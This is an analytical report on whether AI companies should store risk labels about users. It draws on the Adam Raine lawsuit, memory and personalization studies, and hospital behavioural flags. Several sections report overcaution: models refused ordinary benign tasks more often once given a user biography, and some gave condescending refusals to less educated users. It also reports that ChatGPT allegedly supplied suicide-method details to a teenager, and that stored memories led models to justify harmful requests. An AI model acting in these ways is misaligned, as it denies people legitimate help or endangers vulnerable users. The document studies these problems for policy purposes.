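Adam Raine, a California high school student, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide at 16. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and their *First Amended Complaint* accuses the company of defective design, negligence and failure to warn. They allege that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in December and began asking about methods, and that it gave him details. After he attempted suicide in March, it allegedly advised him on hiding the marks. According to Fortune's (2025) account of the complaint, ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

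The complaint says OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. Tech Policy Press reports that 181 of those scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The *Litigation Case Study* from the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that supports the lawsuit, says the flags on his account increased tenfold while ChatGPT kept talking to him.

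According to the complaint, no adequate response followed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the allegation that OpenAI could already stop a conversation or send messages for human review, and that it used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm. By this account, the system detected and recorded the events, but no later system used the record to change the assistant's behaviour.

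OpenAI replied in court on 25 November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. It also said he had told the chatbot that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he started using it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's appeal to a "full reading of his chat history".

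The reply may be a good defence on causation, which is for the court to decide, but it also strengthens the case for keeping a record. Suggesting a helpline is a reasonable answer to a first mention of suicide. By the hundredth, it has plainly not been enough, but a system that judges each message separately will respond as if it were the first. OpenAI's lawyers could see how long he had been in danger because they read the whole history. A simple running count of those mentions, kept while he was alive, would have shown much of the same.

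A label might therefore have helped Adam more than it would have helped in Tumbler Ridge. He was apparently in danger for months, so the label was unlikely to go out of date. But it would have helped only if it had changed ChatGPT's behaviour, and the complaint describes many individual messages that needed a better answer regardless of what came before them. One of the family's proposed remedies, that ChatGPT automatically end a conversation when it turns to methods of suicide or self-harm, needs no history (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

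Human referral would have meant reaching Adam's parents, or at least a trained reviewer. OpenAI did not refer self-harm conversations to the police at the time, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025), and the police would not have been the obvious people to call. A reviewer could have managed to read the 23 messages above 90% confidence, though the same threshold would also have flagged messages from a great many other users. OpenAI has since begun alerting parents when its staff see signs of acute distress, but only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. If Adam's parents had received such an alert in December, they would have had months to get him help.

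A third lawsuit complicates the case for human review. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI deactivated a man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human team restored it the next day even though his chats named people he was targeting. She says that when she later reported him, OpenAI called her report extremely serious but did not restrict him. Police eventually arrested him, and he faced four felony charges. If her account is right, the first flag should have made her report more urgent. That is a reason to keep some flags after a reviewer has dismissed them, despite the danger that two mistaken flags will look more convincing than one.

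### The objection from rare disasters

Privacy and civil liberties critics reply that rare disasters are a poor reason to keep records on everyone. Lawyers and journalists find these cases by starting with a death and reading back through the chats, so every warning looks obvious in hindsight. Nobody reads the chats of people who wrote something similar and hurt no one. There are probably far more of these people, and a rule designed to catch Van Rootselaar would apply to them too. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by September 2025, so false positives could far outnumber real attackers.

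The successes OpenAI cites have the same weakness. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many users or conversations its 200 police referrals came from. A foiled plot shows that a referral can work, but not how many harmless people the police also visited.

The critics' better argument, beyond rarity, is that OpenAI already had the warnings in both main cases. Its staff had read Van Rootselaar's chats, and its classifiers had flagged Adam Raine's messages hundreds of times. Storing more about everyone else would not have changed the decisions the company faced about these two. OpenAI failed to connect records only with Van Rootselaar's second account, and better identification of banned users would address that without keeping records on other users.

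This is a strong objection to searching everyone's ordinary questions for patterns. It is weaker against keeping a short-lived note about someone who has just said that she wants to die, because such notes cover far fewer people, most of whom gave the reason for the note themselves. Suicide is also much more common than mass murder, so a policy for people like Ruth does not have to be based on a handful of disasters.

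Even a narrow record can become public. OpenAI tried to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ruled that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The Canadian Press reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of advice on weapons and explosives. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the case.

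## How does a stored label change what a model says and does?

When Ruth asks about painkillers in September, a note from 3 March affects the answer only if some part of the system uses it. The three main ways to use it are to add the note to the text that the model reads, send her question to another model, or make a separate classifier stricter for her.

### From the note to the answer

Before the user's message, a chat model receives a system prompt, a block of instructions and background that the company supplies and the user normally doesn't see. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersistBench* that leading assistants appear to put all their stored facts about the user in this prompt when a new conversation starts. A label can reach the model the same way. In September the model would receive something like "In March the user said she wanted to die", followed by Ruth's question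 about the dose, and it would use both to write its answer.

This design gives the model the note whether the user asks about painkillers or train times, so the model has to work out how much the note matters. *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether assistants personalise too much, found that memory systems retrieve memories even when they are completely irrelevant, and that models then give them too much attention. A date in the note would at least allow the model to take into account that six months have passed.

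Before any answer is written, a router uses the message, the label or both to pick the model that will reply. OpenAI's routers have done this for acute distress and suspicious cyber requests. If Ruth is sent to a model that is better at medical questions, she may get a better answer about painkillers. If that model is weaker overall, all its answers to her will be worse, including one about a spreadsheet. The original model's behavior doesn't change, so testing that model alone would miss the router's effect.

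A separate classifier can check Ruth's question before the model answers, or check the answer before she sees it. Suppose it gives her question a risk score of 60 out of 100. If the company blocks questions that score above 80 for most users but above 50 for users with a label, it will block Ruth's question because she has a label, but answer the same question from her unlabelled neighbour.

*PSG-Agent* (2025), a research design, gets a similar result by changing the score rather than the threshold. One component builds a profile of the user from the chat history. Another reads the profile and the request, estimates several kinds of harm, and combines the estimates into a score from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, it allows the request, allows it with safeguards, refuses but offers an alternative, or refuses outright. It also writes safety rules for that user, which later checks apply while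 the agent works. The underlying model needs no retraining.

A lower threshold is the easiest of these changes to check in advance. The company can take last month's harmless requests, which already have scores, and count how many scored between 50 and 80. It can't check a note in the prompt this way, because the note might change the tone, detail or accuracy of any answer. Testing that requires running the model with and without the note.

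Several research groups have made comparisons of this kind, but they tested ordinary memories and things users disclosed about themselves, not labels written by a company. A company's label could have a larger effect, because developers can train a model to act on it, as OpenAI did with safety summaries. It could also have a narrower effect if the same training teaches the model when to ignore the label. The experiments are good evidence of how models react to personal information, but their percentages can't be taken as rates for risk labels.

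### One sentence about mental health

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Ruth's case. The experiment used AgentHarm, a set of 176 tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as web search to carry out multi-step jobs. The tasks come in harmful and benign versions.

Eight models attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, they received only the task. In the second, the task followed a short biography of the user, who worked as a project coordinator, liked reading and films, and occasionally travelled. The third added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to that biography. An automated judge counted a refusal if the model refused at any point.

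The two models that refused benign tasks most often, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, also changed the most:

| Benign tasks refused | No biography | Plain biography | Biography plus mental health sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| GPT 5.2 | 11.4% | 15.3% | 15.9% |

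The other four models moved by only about one percentage point in either direction.

Opus refused 49 of 176 harmless tasks with no biography, 67 with the plain biography and 81 when the biography also mentioned mental health. The plain biography therefore accounts for 18 of the 32 extra refusals. For Haiku, it accounts for 15 of 23. Much of this caution can't be a response to mental illness, since the plain biography gives details such as a taste for films and doesn't mention mental health.

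The separate effect of the mental health sentence is also statistically weak. When a researcher tests eight models, one may well show a difference by chance, so Yildirim adjusted the results for the number of tests. Adding the sentence raised Opus's refusals by 8 percentage points, but the p-value rose from 0.013 to 0.100 after the adjustment, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Haiku's rise of 4.5 points was not significant even before the adjustment. The effect of the plain biography was significant for both models after the adjustment, as was the total rise from no biography to the full one.

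Yildirim also used GPT-4o to score how much of each task a model completed, and these scores make an effect of the sentence more likely than those tests suggest. On benign tasks, adding the sentence lowered the average score of each of the eight models, by between 0.7 and 6.2 points. If the sentence made no difference and the models' results were independent, all eight scores would move in the same direction in only about one in 128 experiments. The sentence probably makes models slightly less helpful, but the experiment can't reliably measure the size of the effect for any one model.

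It is less clear that disclosing a mental health condition affects models more than disclosing a physical one. Yildirim repeated the test on DeepSeek 3.2, GPT 5.2 and Sonnet 4.5, replacing the mental health sentence with "I have a chronic health condition" or "I have a physical disability". Neither physical condition reliably lowered completion of benign tasks below the level for the plain biography, while the mental health sentence did so for DeepSeek and Sonnet. However, those two drops had not survived the statistical correction in the main analysis, and they did here only because the correction covered three models instead of eight. Only DeepSeek completed reliably fewer benign tasks with the mental health sentence than with the chronic health condition. Opus and Haiku were not part of this check, so it is unknown whether a physical condition would have raised their refusals as much.

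The benign tasks are counterparts of malicious ones, and Opus refused more than a quarter of them even when it knew nothing about the user. An assistant is much less likely to refuse when Ruth asks for a recipe. Refusal rates for her painkiller question could be closer to these, since it also resembles a dangerous request.

The extra caution helped somewhat on the harmful tasks. DeepSeek refused 47.7% of them when given no biography and 61.9% when given the full one, and it completed less of the harmful work. This protection was unreliable under adversarial prompts.

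Yildirim offers several explanations for the caution. The model may treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability, a separate safety filter may react to the words "mental health", or the biography may distract the model from its instructions. An outsider who sees only the answers can't easily tell these apart, but the fix depends on the cause, because retraining the model wouldn't change a filter that reacts to keywords.

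### Worse help without a refusal

Counting refusals misses some of the harm. GPT 5.2's completion score on benign tasks fell from 62.3% with no biography to 51.9% with the full biography, while its refusals rose by only 4.5 points. Refusals therefore probably explain less than half of the drop. The rest seems to come from tasks the model accepted but did less well, which a user would find much harder to notice.

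An older experiment found the same problem with factual questions. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The correct answers did not depend on the user, but on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. Accuracy dropped most for users in both groups.

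Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography of the user. In some refusals, it told the user that a question was too technical for someone from a small village, although it answered the same question correctly for other people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users, compared with below 1% for highly educated users.

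These models are long out of date, and the invented biographies were close to caricature, which may have exaggerated the effect. The result is still a useful warning about labels. None of the biographies included a request for simpler or more cautious answers, but the models treated the description of a person as a reason to give that person less. A note saying that someone was once suicidal could have a similar effect.

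*OP-Bench* found a milder version of this in assistants with memory. They used more deferential and hesitant words, such as "might", and gave more similar answers to related questions. If Ruth asked about stretches, mattresses and painkillers, an assistant with a note about March could gently suggest seeing a doctor each time.

### Memories in the wrong conversation

Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether a memory from one part of someone's life affects answers about another. They gave 18 models a question and a set of memories, some of them irrelevant to the question, then used another model to judge whether the memories had distorted the answer. The median model failed on 53% of these cases. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, at 4%, and a version of Qwen3 had the highest, at 91%.

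The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then had people check that the combinations were realistic, so the 53% is not a rate for everyday use. They also asked each question three times and counted a failure if any answer misused a memory. If the answers were independent, a model that misused a memory in 22% of them would fail about 53% of the cases.

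Some models mistakenly linked two subjects because they shared a broad theme, and others reacted to a phrase that appeared in both the memory and the question. A third mistake was to apply the user's characteristics to somebody else. If Ruth asked about a safe dose for her father, for example, the model might answer as though he had been suicidal. When the researchers gave each question a random set of memories taken from other cases, failures fell by a factor of between 2 and 12. Models are evidently much better at ignoring a memory that has nothing to do with the question than one that seems related. Thoughts of suicide can seem related to many subjects, including medicine, sleep, bridges, insurance and wills.

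In a separate set of questions, the memories described the user's beliefs or identity, but the right answer did not depend on them. The median model failed on about 97% of these by deferring to the memory. *PersistBench* did not test the equivalent failure with a risk label, in which a model would give more weight to the note's account of Ruth than to what she was telling it now.

GPT-5.2's low rate shows that leakage is avoidable, but the model may still have been affected, because the judge looked for visible signs of a memory in the answer. A model can help a user less because of something it knows about them without mentioning it. In Yildirim's tests, GPT-5.2's completion rate on benign tasks was about 10 points lower when it had the full biography.

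### When personal details make a model less careful

Personal information can also make a model more likely to give harmful answers. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, asked five models harmful questions, with and without memories of a user's hobbies, work and daily routines. The memories were innocent and not designed to trick the model, but the share of harmful answers rose with every combination of model and memory system. The smallest relative rise was 15.8%, for GPT-4o-mini (from 23.1% of answers to 26.8%), and the largest was 243.7%, for DeepSeek-V3.2 (from 9.0% to 30.9%).

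Guo and colleagues call this "intent legitimation", meaning that the model uses stored information about the user to find an innocent reason for a harmful request. In one of their examples, an agent had a memory that the user went hiking, so it interpreted a harmful request as a question about campfires and answered it. The researchers also found that in one small model, Qwen3-8B, adding memories moved the internal representations of harmful questions closer to those of harmless ones, which is what we would expect if this explanation is right.

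The effect was strongest when the memory and the request shared a theme. The researchers added harmless conversations about depression, illness, loneliness, irritability or money trouble, and harmful answers increased mainly in the matching category. Without memories, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of the questions about self-harm. With memories of ordinary life, the rate was between 20% and 40%, depending on the memory system. In another test, with questions tailored to each user, the largest increase was for a simulated user, Deborah, who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support.

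Yildirim's experiment also tested DeepSeek 3.2, and there personal details made it complete fewer harmful tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks were different, but it suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the kind of detail and not only on the model. Unlike a bare statement that someone has a mental health condition, a memory about hiking gives a model an innocent reason for a dangerous request.

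Ruth's account could hold both kinds. If she asked about large doses, a memory that she takes painkillers for her back would make the question look routine, while the note from March would make it look alarming. A company that tested its label without the user's other memories could easily misjudge the size of the label's effect, and perhaps its direction.

### Does knowing the user make answers safer?

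The case for giving the model a label is that some answers are safe for most people but dangerous for a few. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) calls such an answer a "user-specific unsafe response". Telling Ruth the maximum dose of a painkiller would be one if she were planning an overdose.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much the safety of advice on health and money depends on who receives it. Professionals wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions without access to the profiles, and another model rated the answers for safety on a scale from 1 to 7. Without a user profile, the ratings averaged about 5, or "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, ratings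 of the same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, the ratings stayed the same or rose.

This supports the idea that an assistant with no knowledge of its user can give bad advice to the people who most need good advice. The size of the gap is less certain, because a judge that has just read a list of someone's problems may find risks more easily, and the researchers did not formally check its ratings against those of human experts.

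They then gave the answering model some of the missing information by adding one, three or five facts about the user to the question. One version used the facts users said they would be most likely to mention, and the other used the facts professionals considered most important for safe advice. Neither version fully closed the gap. A model can have the right information about someone and still give them unsuitable advice, so even a true label doesn't guarantee a safer answer.

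OpenAI's tests found that safety summaries led to safer answers, but a model that was cautious with every user could also have done well on those tests. The definition of safety in *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* has a similar weakness, because it requires the model to recognise the risk to a particular user and then refuse. A model that asked Ruth how she was before answering might fail that standard.

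### How users experience the caution

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in conversations about mental health. They defined a refusal as any reply that failed to engage with the request as the user expected, including a polite change of subject. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, and interviewed 16 of these 53 people. Thirteen of the 32 users had met refusals when they sought support.

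Users described shame, anger and a feeling of being watched. One was discussing how alcohol affects people as they age when the assistant said it could not give medical advice. He said he no longer knew what "they" would do with the information, because they didn't seem to be on his side. Another was discussing prayer when, in her words, "suddenly the safety model pops up". She may have been right that a different model had taken over, but users usually can't check this.

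One user preferred blunt refusals to gentle ones because blunt ones at least made it clear that something she had said had triggered them. Gentle refusals mixed standard phrases into what looked like normal replies, and over time she found it harder to work out what was going on. Caution caused by a risk label is likely to be gentle in the same way, and it is even harder to recognise if the label comes from a conversation months earlier.

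Some users later accepted the refusals. One man, who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, said later that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help. Another understood that the refusal was a safety measure but still felt that nobody could help him. Participants also rated example refusals on a 7-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.49 for the short-term effect and 4.07 for the long-term effect. Both are close to neutral, even though most of the examples came from complaints in the news or on Reddit.

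The study interviewed only six users, so it can describe these reactions but not show how common they are. It gives some support to labelling theory's prediction that Ruth might hide her next crisis. The man who had asked about alcohol had valued the assistant because he could be honest with it, and after the refusal he felt unsafe. But none of the users was reacting to a label they knew about, so the prediction itself remains untested.

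A model can also withdraw without refusing anything. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients in conversations with one open model, OLMo-2-32b. Each of seven messages revealed another risk factor, such as a past suicide attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The model almost always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but it invited the client to keep talking in only 14% of its replies. When a message disclosed past self-injury, the model was about a sixth as likely to invite further conversation if that message came seventh as it was if the message came first.

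Judd and colleagues regard it as contrary to good clinical practice for a model to become less inviting as risk factors accumulate, because talking directly about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. Their design can't separate the effect of the risk factors from the effect of conversation length, since both increased together. The model might also become less inviting in a long chat about gardening. If the risk factors are the cause, a stored label could make a model less inviting from the first message of a new conversation.

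### Keeping a memory to relevant requests

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several on five models. An instruction to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary reduced leakage, but the model also stopped using memories that would have helped. The best balance came from a prompt improved by an automated procedure based on the models' mistakes. Its instructions were to sort memories into directly relevant, relevant as context, and irrelevant, and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

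A filter goes further and keeps some memories from reaching the model. One common type converts the memory and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and passes on the memory only if the two are similar enough. When the researchers raised the required similarity from 0% to 60%, average leakage fell from 50% to zero, but the models then failed to use helpful memories properly in 97% of cases, up from 20%.

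Text similarity is a particularly poor way to decide when to show a model a risk label. The note "She said she wanted to die" and the question "What is the maximum dose for back pain?" have little in common as text, so a strict filter would probably drop the note in the kind of situation safety summaries exist for. A loose filter might include the note when Ruth asked for help with a detective story.

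A separate model can choose the memories instead, and could in principle infer why an overdose connects the two sentences. In *PersistBench*, this reduced leakage from 50% to 31% but raised failures with helpful memories from 19% to 27%. This is a much better tradeoff than the strict similarity filter's, though most of the leakage remains.

Guo and colleagues' system left memories in place but looked for any that might make a harmful request seem justified, then inserted a short reminder not to use them that way. Harmful answers fell by 27.4% on average across three memory systems. Two of the systems remained about as good at recalling useful facts, but the third became clearly worse. A company could write the opposite reminder for a risk label, telling the model that the note is six months old and is not a reason to withhold ordinary information. It might not work as well, because it would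 be meant to make models less careful, whereas the original was meant to make them more careful.

Pulipaka and colleagues recommend that systems use memory depending on the subject or purpose of the request. For labels, the system could first judge Ruth's question without the note, and fetch the note only if the question concerned something like medication or weapons. OpenAI's move towards request-level checks for cybersecurity follows similar reasoning. The advantage over a prompt is that the note can't affect an answer about train times if the model never receives it. But somebody has to choose the list of subjects, and a dangerous question on a subject outside it would get an ordinary answer.

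Even a perfect filter would pass the note to the model when Ruth asked about painkillers, because the note is relevant there whether or not it is still true. For such questions, the company has to limit how the note affects the answer as well as when the model sees it. Users in Tang and colleagues' study wanted the assistant to ask what they meant before it refused. One of the professionals described how clinicians raise their level of concern step by step as they learn whether someone has a plan and the means to carry it out. An assistant could similarly ask Ruth about her back and how she has been since the spring, then decide how to answer based on what she says.

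## What do warning labels in medical records do to patients' care?

Hospitals put warnings on patients' records long before chatbots had memories. Some warn about physical conditions, such as a penicillin allergy, and veterans' hospitals in the United States also flag patients at high risk of suicide. The closest match to an AI company's risk label is the behavioural flag, which alerts staff through a patient's electronic record to earlier violent, threatening or disruptive behaviour. A nurse can see the flag before she meets the patient, much as a model receives a note about Ruth before it answers her question.

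Most research on these flags compares patients who have one with patients who don't. These comparisons can show that flagged patients get different care, but not that the flag causes the difference, because whatever led staff to flag a patient may also affect how that patient is treated. Only a few studies avoid this problem.

### Fewer tests for flagged patients

*Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* (Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues, 2023) examined 426,858 visits to three emergency departments in Philadelphia between 2017 and 2019. Any nurse, technician or doctor there could add a flag, but only 683 of about 195,600 patients had one, or 3.5 per 1,000. Staff ordered fewer laboratory tests, scans and medicines during flagged visits than during other visits.

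A doctor who sees a warning about violence might well keep the visit short, but flagged patients may also get fewer tests for other reasons. For example, a man who angrily swears at a nurse, refuses a blood test and walks out gets no test and may get a flag, both because of his anger. Agarwal and colleagues found that patients left against medical advice or before a clinician had seen them in about 15% of flagged visits, a higher share than in other visits. Staff also put 9.8% of flagged visits in the least urgent category, compared with 3.0% of other visits, and people with minor complaints need fewer tests.

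Illness could also explain this pattern, even though sick people usually need more tests. Flagged patients averaged about ten visits over the three years, while other patients averaged about two. Someone whose addiction or mental illness brings them back every few months has more chances to clash with staff, and their doctors have less reason to repeat recent tests. In a separate analysis of 881 people who averaged more than six visits a year, 178 per 1,000 had a flag, about 50 times the rate in the main group.

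The comparison of tests did not adjust for any of this. To learn how much the flag itself matters, researchers could compare the same patients' visits shortly before and after it appeared, although the incident that led to the flag might also have changed how patients and staff behaved. Flags could plausibly reduce testing, but this study can't show that they do.

### Who gets a flag

The Philadelphia departments flagged 4.0 of every 1,000 Black patients and 2.4 of every 1,000 White patients. The gap remained after Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, hospital and the timing of visits. They had no data on why staff placed each flag, so they could not tell whether the patients had behaved differently or staff had reacted differently to the same behaviour.

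Foltz, Badolato and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity*, came closer to separating these explanations. They studied 5,121 mental health visits to a children's emergency department, where a psychiatric social worker can fill in a short form about a patient's aggression. The social worker decides whether the risk is low, moderate or high, because the form doesn't calculate a score. Among patients with a completed form, social workers rated 19.8% of Black youths, 9.8% of White youths and 4.7% of Hispanic youths as high-risk.

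The researchers then looked only at patients whose form recorded a history of violence and no other aggressive behaviour. Social workers rated 72 of 222 Black patients in this group (32%) as high-risk, compared with 3 of 28 White patients (11%). Only three White patients were rated high-risk, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The form also doesn't distinguish a shove in the playground from a stabbing, but the social worker may have known which it was. Still, this is better evidence of unequal treatment than the Philadelphia figures, because it compares patients whose recorded behaviour was similar.

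At the same hospital, a label can outlast the judgement behind it. Once a social worker rates a patient as high-risk, an alert appears at every later emergency visit, even if another social worker has since rated the patient as low-risk.

A flag can also end up on the wrong person's record. *Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (Edwell, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 236 flags in 55,865 hospital stays and other encounters with children in San Francisco between 2012 and 2021. Babies under one had 88 of them. Babies that young can't threaten staff, so the researchers concluded that staff were probably flagging some children because of their parents. Anyone who opened a flagged child's record had to close a pop-up about the flag before continuing. The hospital had no guidelines at the time on what justified a flag or when to remove it, so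 a warning about an angry father could in principle still appear years later when a grandmother brought the child in.

Some of the flags on babies may have been accurate, since 80 of the 236 recorded a hold by child protective services, which can apply to a newborn. But flags were unevenly distributed by race and insurance. Black children accounted for 8.4% of encounters and 25% of flags, and after adjustment for insurance and other factors they had about twice the flag rate of White children. Children with government insurance had about 2.6 times the rate of those with private insurance. Edwell and colleagues did not measure whether flagged children received worse care.

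Researchers at both hospital systems favour limits on how long a flag lasts. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a team should approve each flag, staff should consider removing it after later visits without trouble, and it could expire after a set time, such as one year from the incident. They did not test any of these changes, so their work does not show that patients stop being dangerous after a year. The San Francisco hospitals have since begun reviewing each new flag and now keep flags for at most three years.

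### One patient, two notes

The clearest evidence that a record can change care comes from a randomised experiment with 413 medical students and residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) at one American teaching hospital. Each read one of two notes about Mr R, an invented 28-year-old patient with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that can cause attacks of severe pain. He had come to the emergency department with one of these attacks.

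The two notes contained the same medical information but described him differently. In the neutral note he still had pain of 10 out of 10, while in the stigmatising note he insisted that his pain was "still a 10". The neutral note described him as not tolerating his oxygen mask, and the stigmatising one described him as refusing it. The stigmatising note also called him "narcotic dependent" and mentioned him hanging out with friends outside a McDonald's. The researchers took this kind of language from real records at the hospital.

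Participants rated their attitude to Mr R on a scale from 7 to 35, where higher scores are more positive. The average was 25.1 after the neutral note and 20.3 after the stigmatising one. Residents also chose his pain treatment, which the researchers scored from 2 to 7 for intensity. The average was 5.3 among those who read the neutral note and 4.7 among those who read the stigmatising one. Because the researchers assigned the notes at random and both described the same patient, the wording must have caused most or all of these differences.

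The effect on treatment is moderate, about an eighth of the full scale. It may be smaller with real notes, because the researchers packed many unflattering details into a single page and doctors may take more care with a person in front of them than with a vignette. Both groups also had a note, so the experiment tested the note's tone rather than the presence of a flag. A plainly worded warning might have done no harm.

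When asked afterwards, 55% of those who read the stigmatising note thought the doctor who wrote it had a negative attitude towards the patient, compared with 12% of those who read the neutral version. Many could also point to the phrases that gave this impression. The researchers found this hopeful because training might build on it, but as a group, the readers of the stigmatising note still gave Mr R weaker treatment.

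Mr R's condition was a realistic choice. Of 500 patients who came to Philadelphia emergency departments about sickle cell disease, 45 (9%) had a behavioural flag. They averaged about 14 visits each, so busy staff had many chances to see them in severe pain. Agarwal and colleagues analysed them separately, partly because clinicians may be more likely to see behaviour during a pain crisis as deserving a flag.

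### When a known diagnosis hides a new illness

An accurate record can also mislead a doctor. In diagnostic overshadowing, clinicians wrongly attribute a physical symptom to a mental illness they already know about. For *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process*, Shefer, Henderson and colleagues (2014) interviewed 39 doctors and nurses at four British hospitals. The staff described cases in which a patient's mental illness, or something related to it, had led to a wrong diagnosis or late treatment. The interviews show that staff recognise the problem in their own work, but do not measure how often it happens.

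A study of Ontario hospital records covered 6,784 people who went to emergency departments with a heart attack in 2004 and 2005. Later tests confirmed every heart attack, so all of these patients should have received urgent attention. Triage nurses gave a low priority to 39.1% of those with a history of depression in their chart, compared with 32.7% of the others. After adjustment for other differences between patients, a charted history of depression raised the odds of a low priority by 26%.

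The delays continued after that first assessment. Patients with a history of depression waited a median of 53 minutes for clot-dissolving drugs, compared with 37 for other patients. For a balloon procedure to open a blocked artery, the median waits were 251 and 110 minutes, but this gap is less certain because few patients had the procedure. Most of the delays remained after the researchers accounted for the nurse's priority score, which suggests that doctors and other staff were also slower to act.

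The researchers also looked at asthma and chronic lung disease to check whether any extra diagnosis might distract staff. Neither reliably raised the odds of a low priority. The estimate for asthma was towards lower odds, which makes the contrast with depression convincing. The estimate for chronic lung disease was a 12% increase, close enough to the figure for depression that the two may not really differ.

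This is still an association. People with depression might describe chest pain less clearly, or seem so anxious that even a nurse who hadn't read their chart would suspect a panic attack. But everyone in the study had the same confirmed emergency, so this is much stronger evidence than comparing everyone with a flag to everyone without one.

A label from March about Ruth's suicidal thoughts could lead to a similar mistake. If she told the assistant in September that her back hurt and her legs had gone numb, it should tell her to see a doctor immediately. An assistant that steered the conversation towards her mood would delay that advice, even if the label was accurate and the assistant was being kind.

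Patients also describe effects outside medicine. In the interview study *Although I'm mentally ill*, one participant with diagnoses of borderline personality disorder and cannabis abuse said that, when dealing with a youth welfare office and a court, they never felt there was "a chance" once the diagnosis came out.

### Rosenhan's famous experiment

An often-cited study of psychiatric labels is *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (Rosenhan, 1973). David Rosenhan, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that he and seven other healthy people got admitted to 12 psychiatric hospitals by claiming to hear voices that said "empty", "hollow" and "thud". Once inside, they behaved normally. They stayed for an average of 19 days, and staff never detected them. In all but one case, the hospital diagnosed schizophrenia and discharged the patient with the illness "in remission".

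Rosenhan argued that a label of schizophrenia stuck to a person whatever they did afterwards. In his account of a study that sent people posing as patients into psychiatric hospitals, 35 of the 118 patients on the first three admission wards said they suspected the impostors, often because they saw them taking notes. Staff also saw the note-taking but did not suspect them.

The journalist Susannah Cahalan investigated the study for her book *The Great Pretender* and found serious problems. Rosenhan had claimed that, apart from the voices and some details of identity and work, the participants told the truth about themselves. Distillations' *The Fraud That Transformed Psychiatry* (2024), a podcast from the Science History Institute, recounts that Rosenhan's own hospital record shows otherwise. He told doctors that he had put copper pots over his ears to keep out noises and had been suicidal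 for months, so a psychiatrist had good reason to admit him. According to Cahalan, he also made up a passage that the paper presented as a quotation from a patient's record.

Cahalan found only two people other than Rosenhan who had taken part, and Undark (2019) reports that their accounts differ meaningfully from his. One of them, Harry Lando, had enjoyed his stay at a friendly hospital with unlocked doors. Rosenhan left Lando's data out of the results and said in a footnote that Lando had falsified parts of his personal history. Cahalan hired a private detective but never identified the other six, and nobody came forward after her book appeared.

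The sociologist Andrew Scull, who saw the records Cahalan had collected, calls the research a "spectacularly successful case of scientific fraud" in *Rosenhan revisited* (2023). Rosenhan and at least two students did enter hospitals, but no one can now reliably separate the true parts of the study from the invented ones, so it should not count as evidence that labels persist. The sickle cell experiment and the Ontario records are much more trustworthy.

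### Do flags prevent violence?

Hospitals introduced behavioural flags because patients were attacking staff. About three-quarters of emergency nurses and a quarter of emergency doctors in the United States have been physically assaulted at work, according to research that Agarwal and colleagues cite. If flags prevent some of these attacks, that benefit has to be weighed against the harm they may do to patients.

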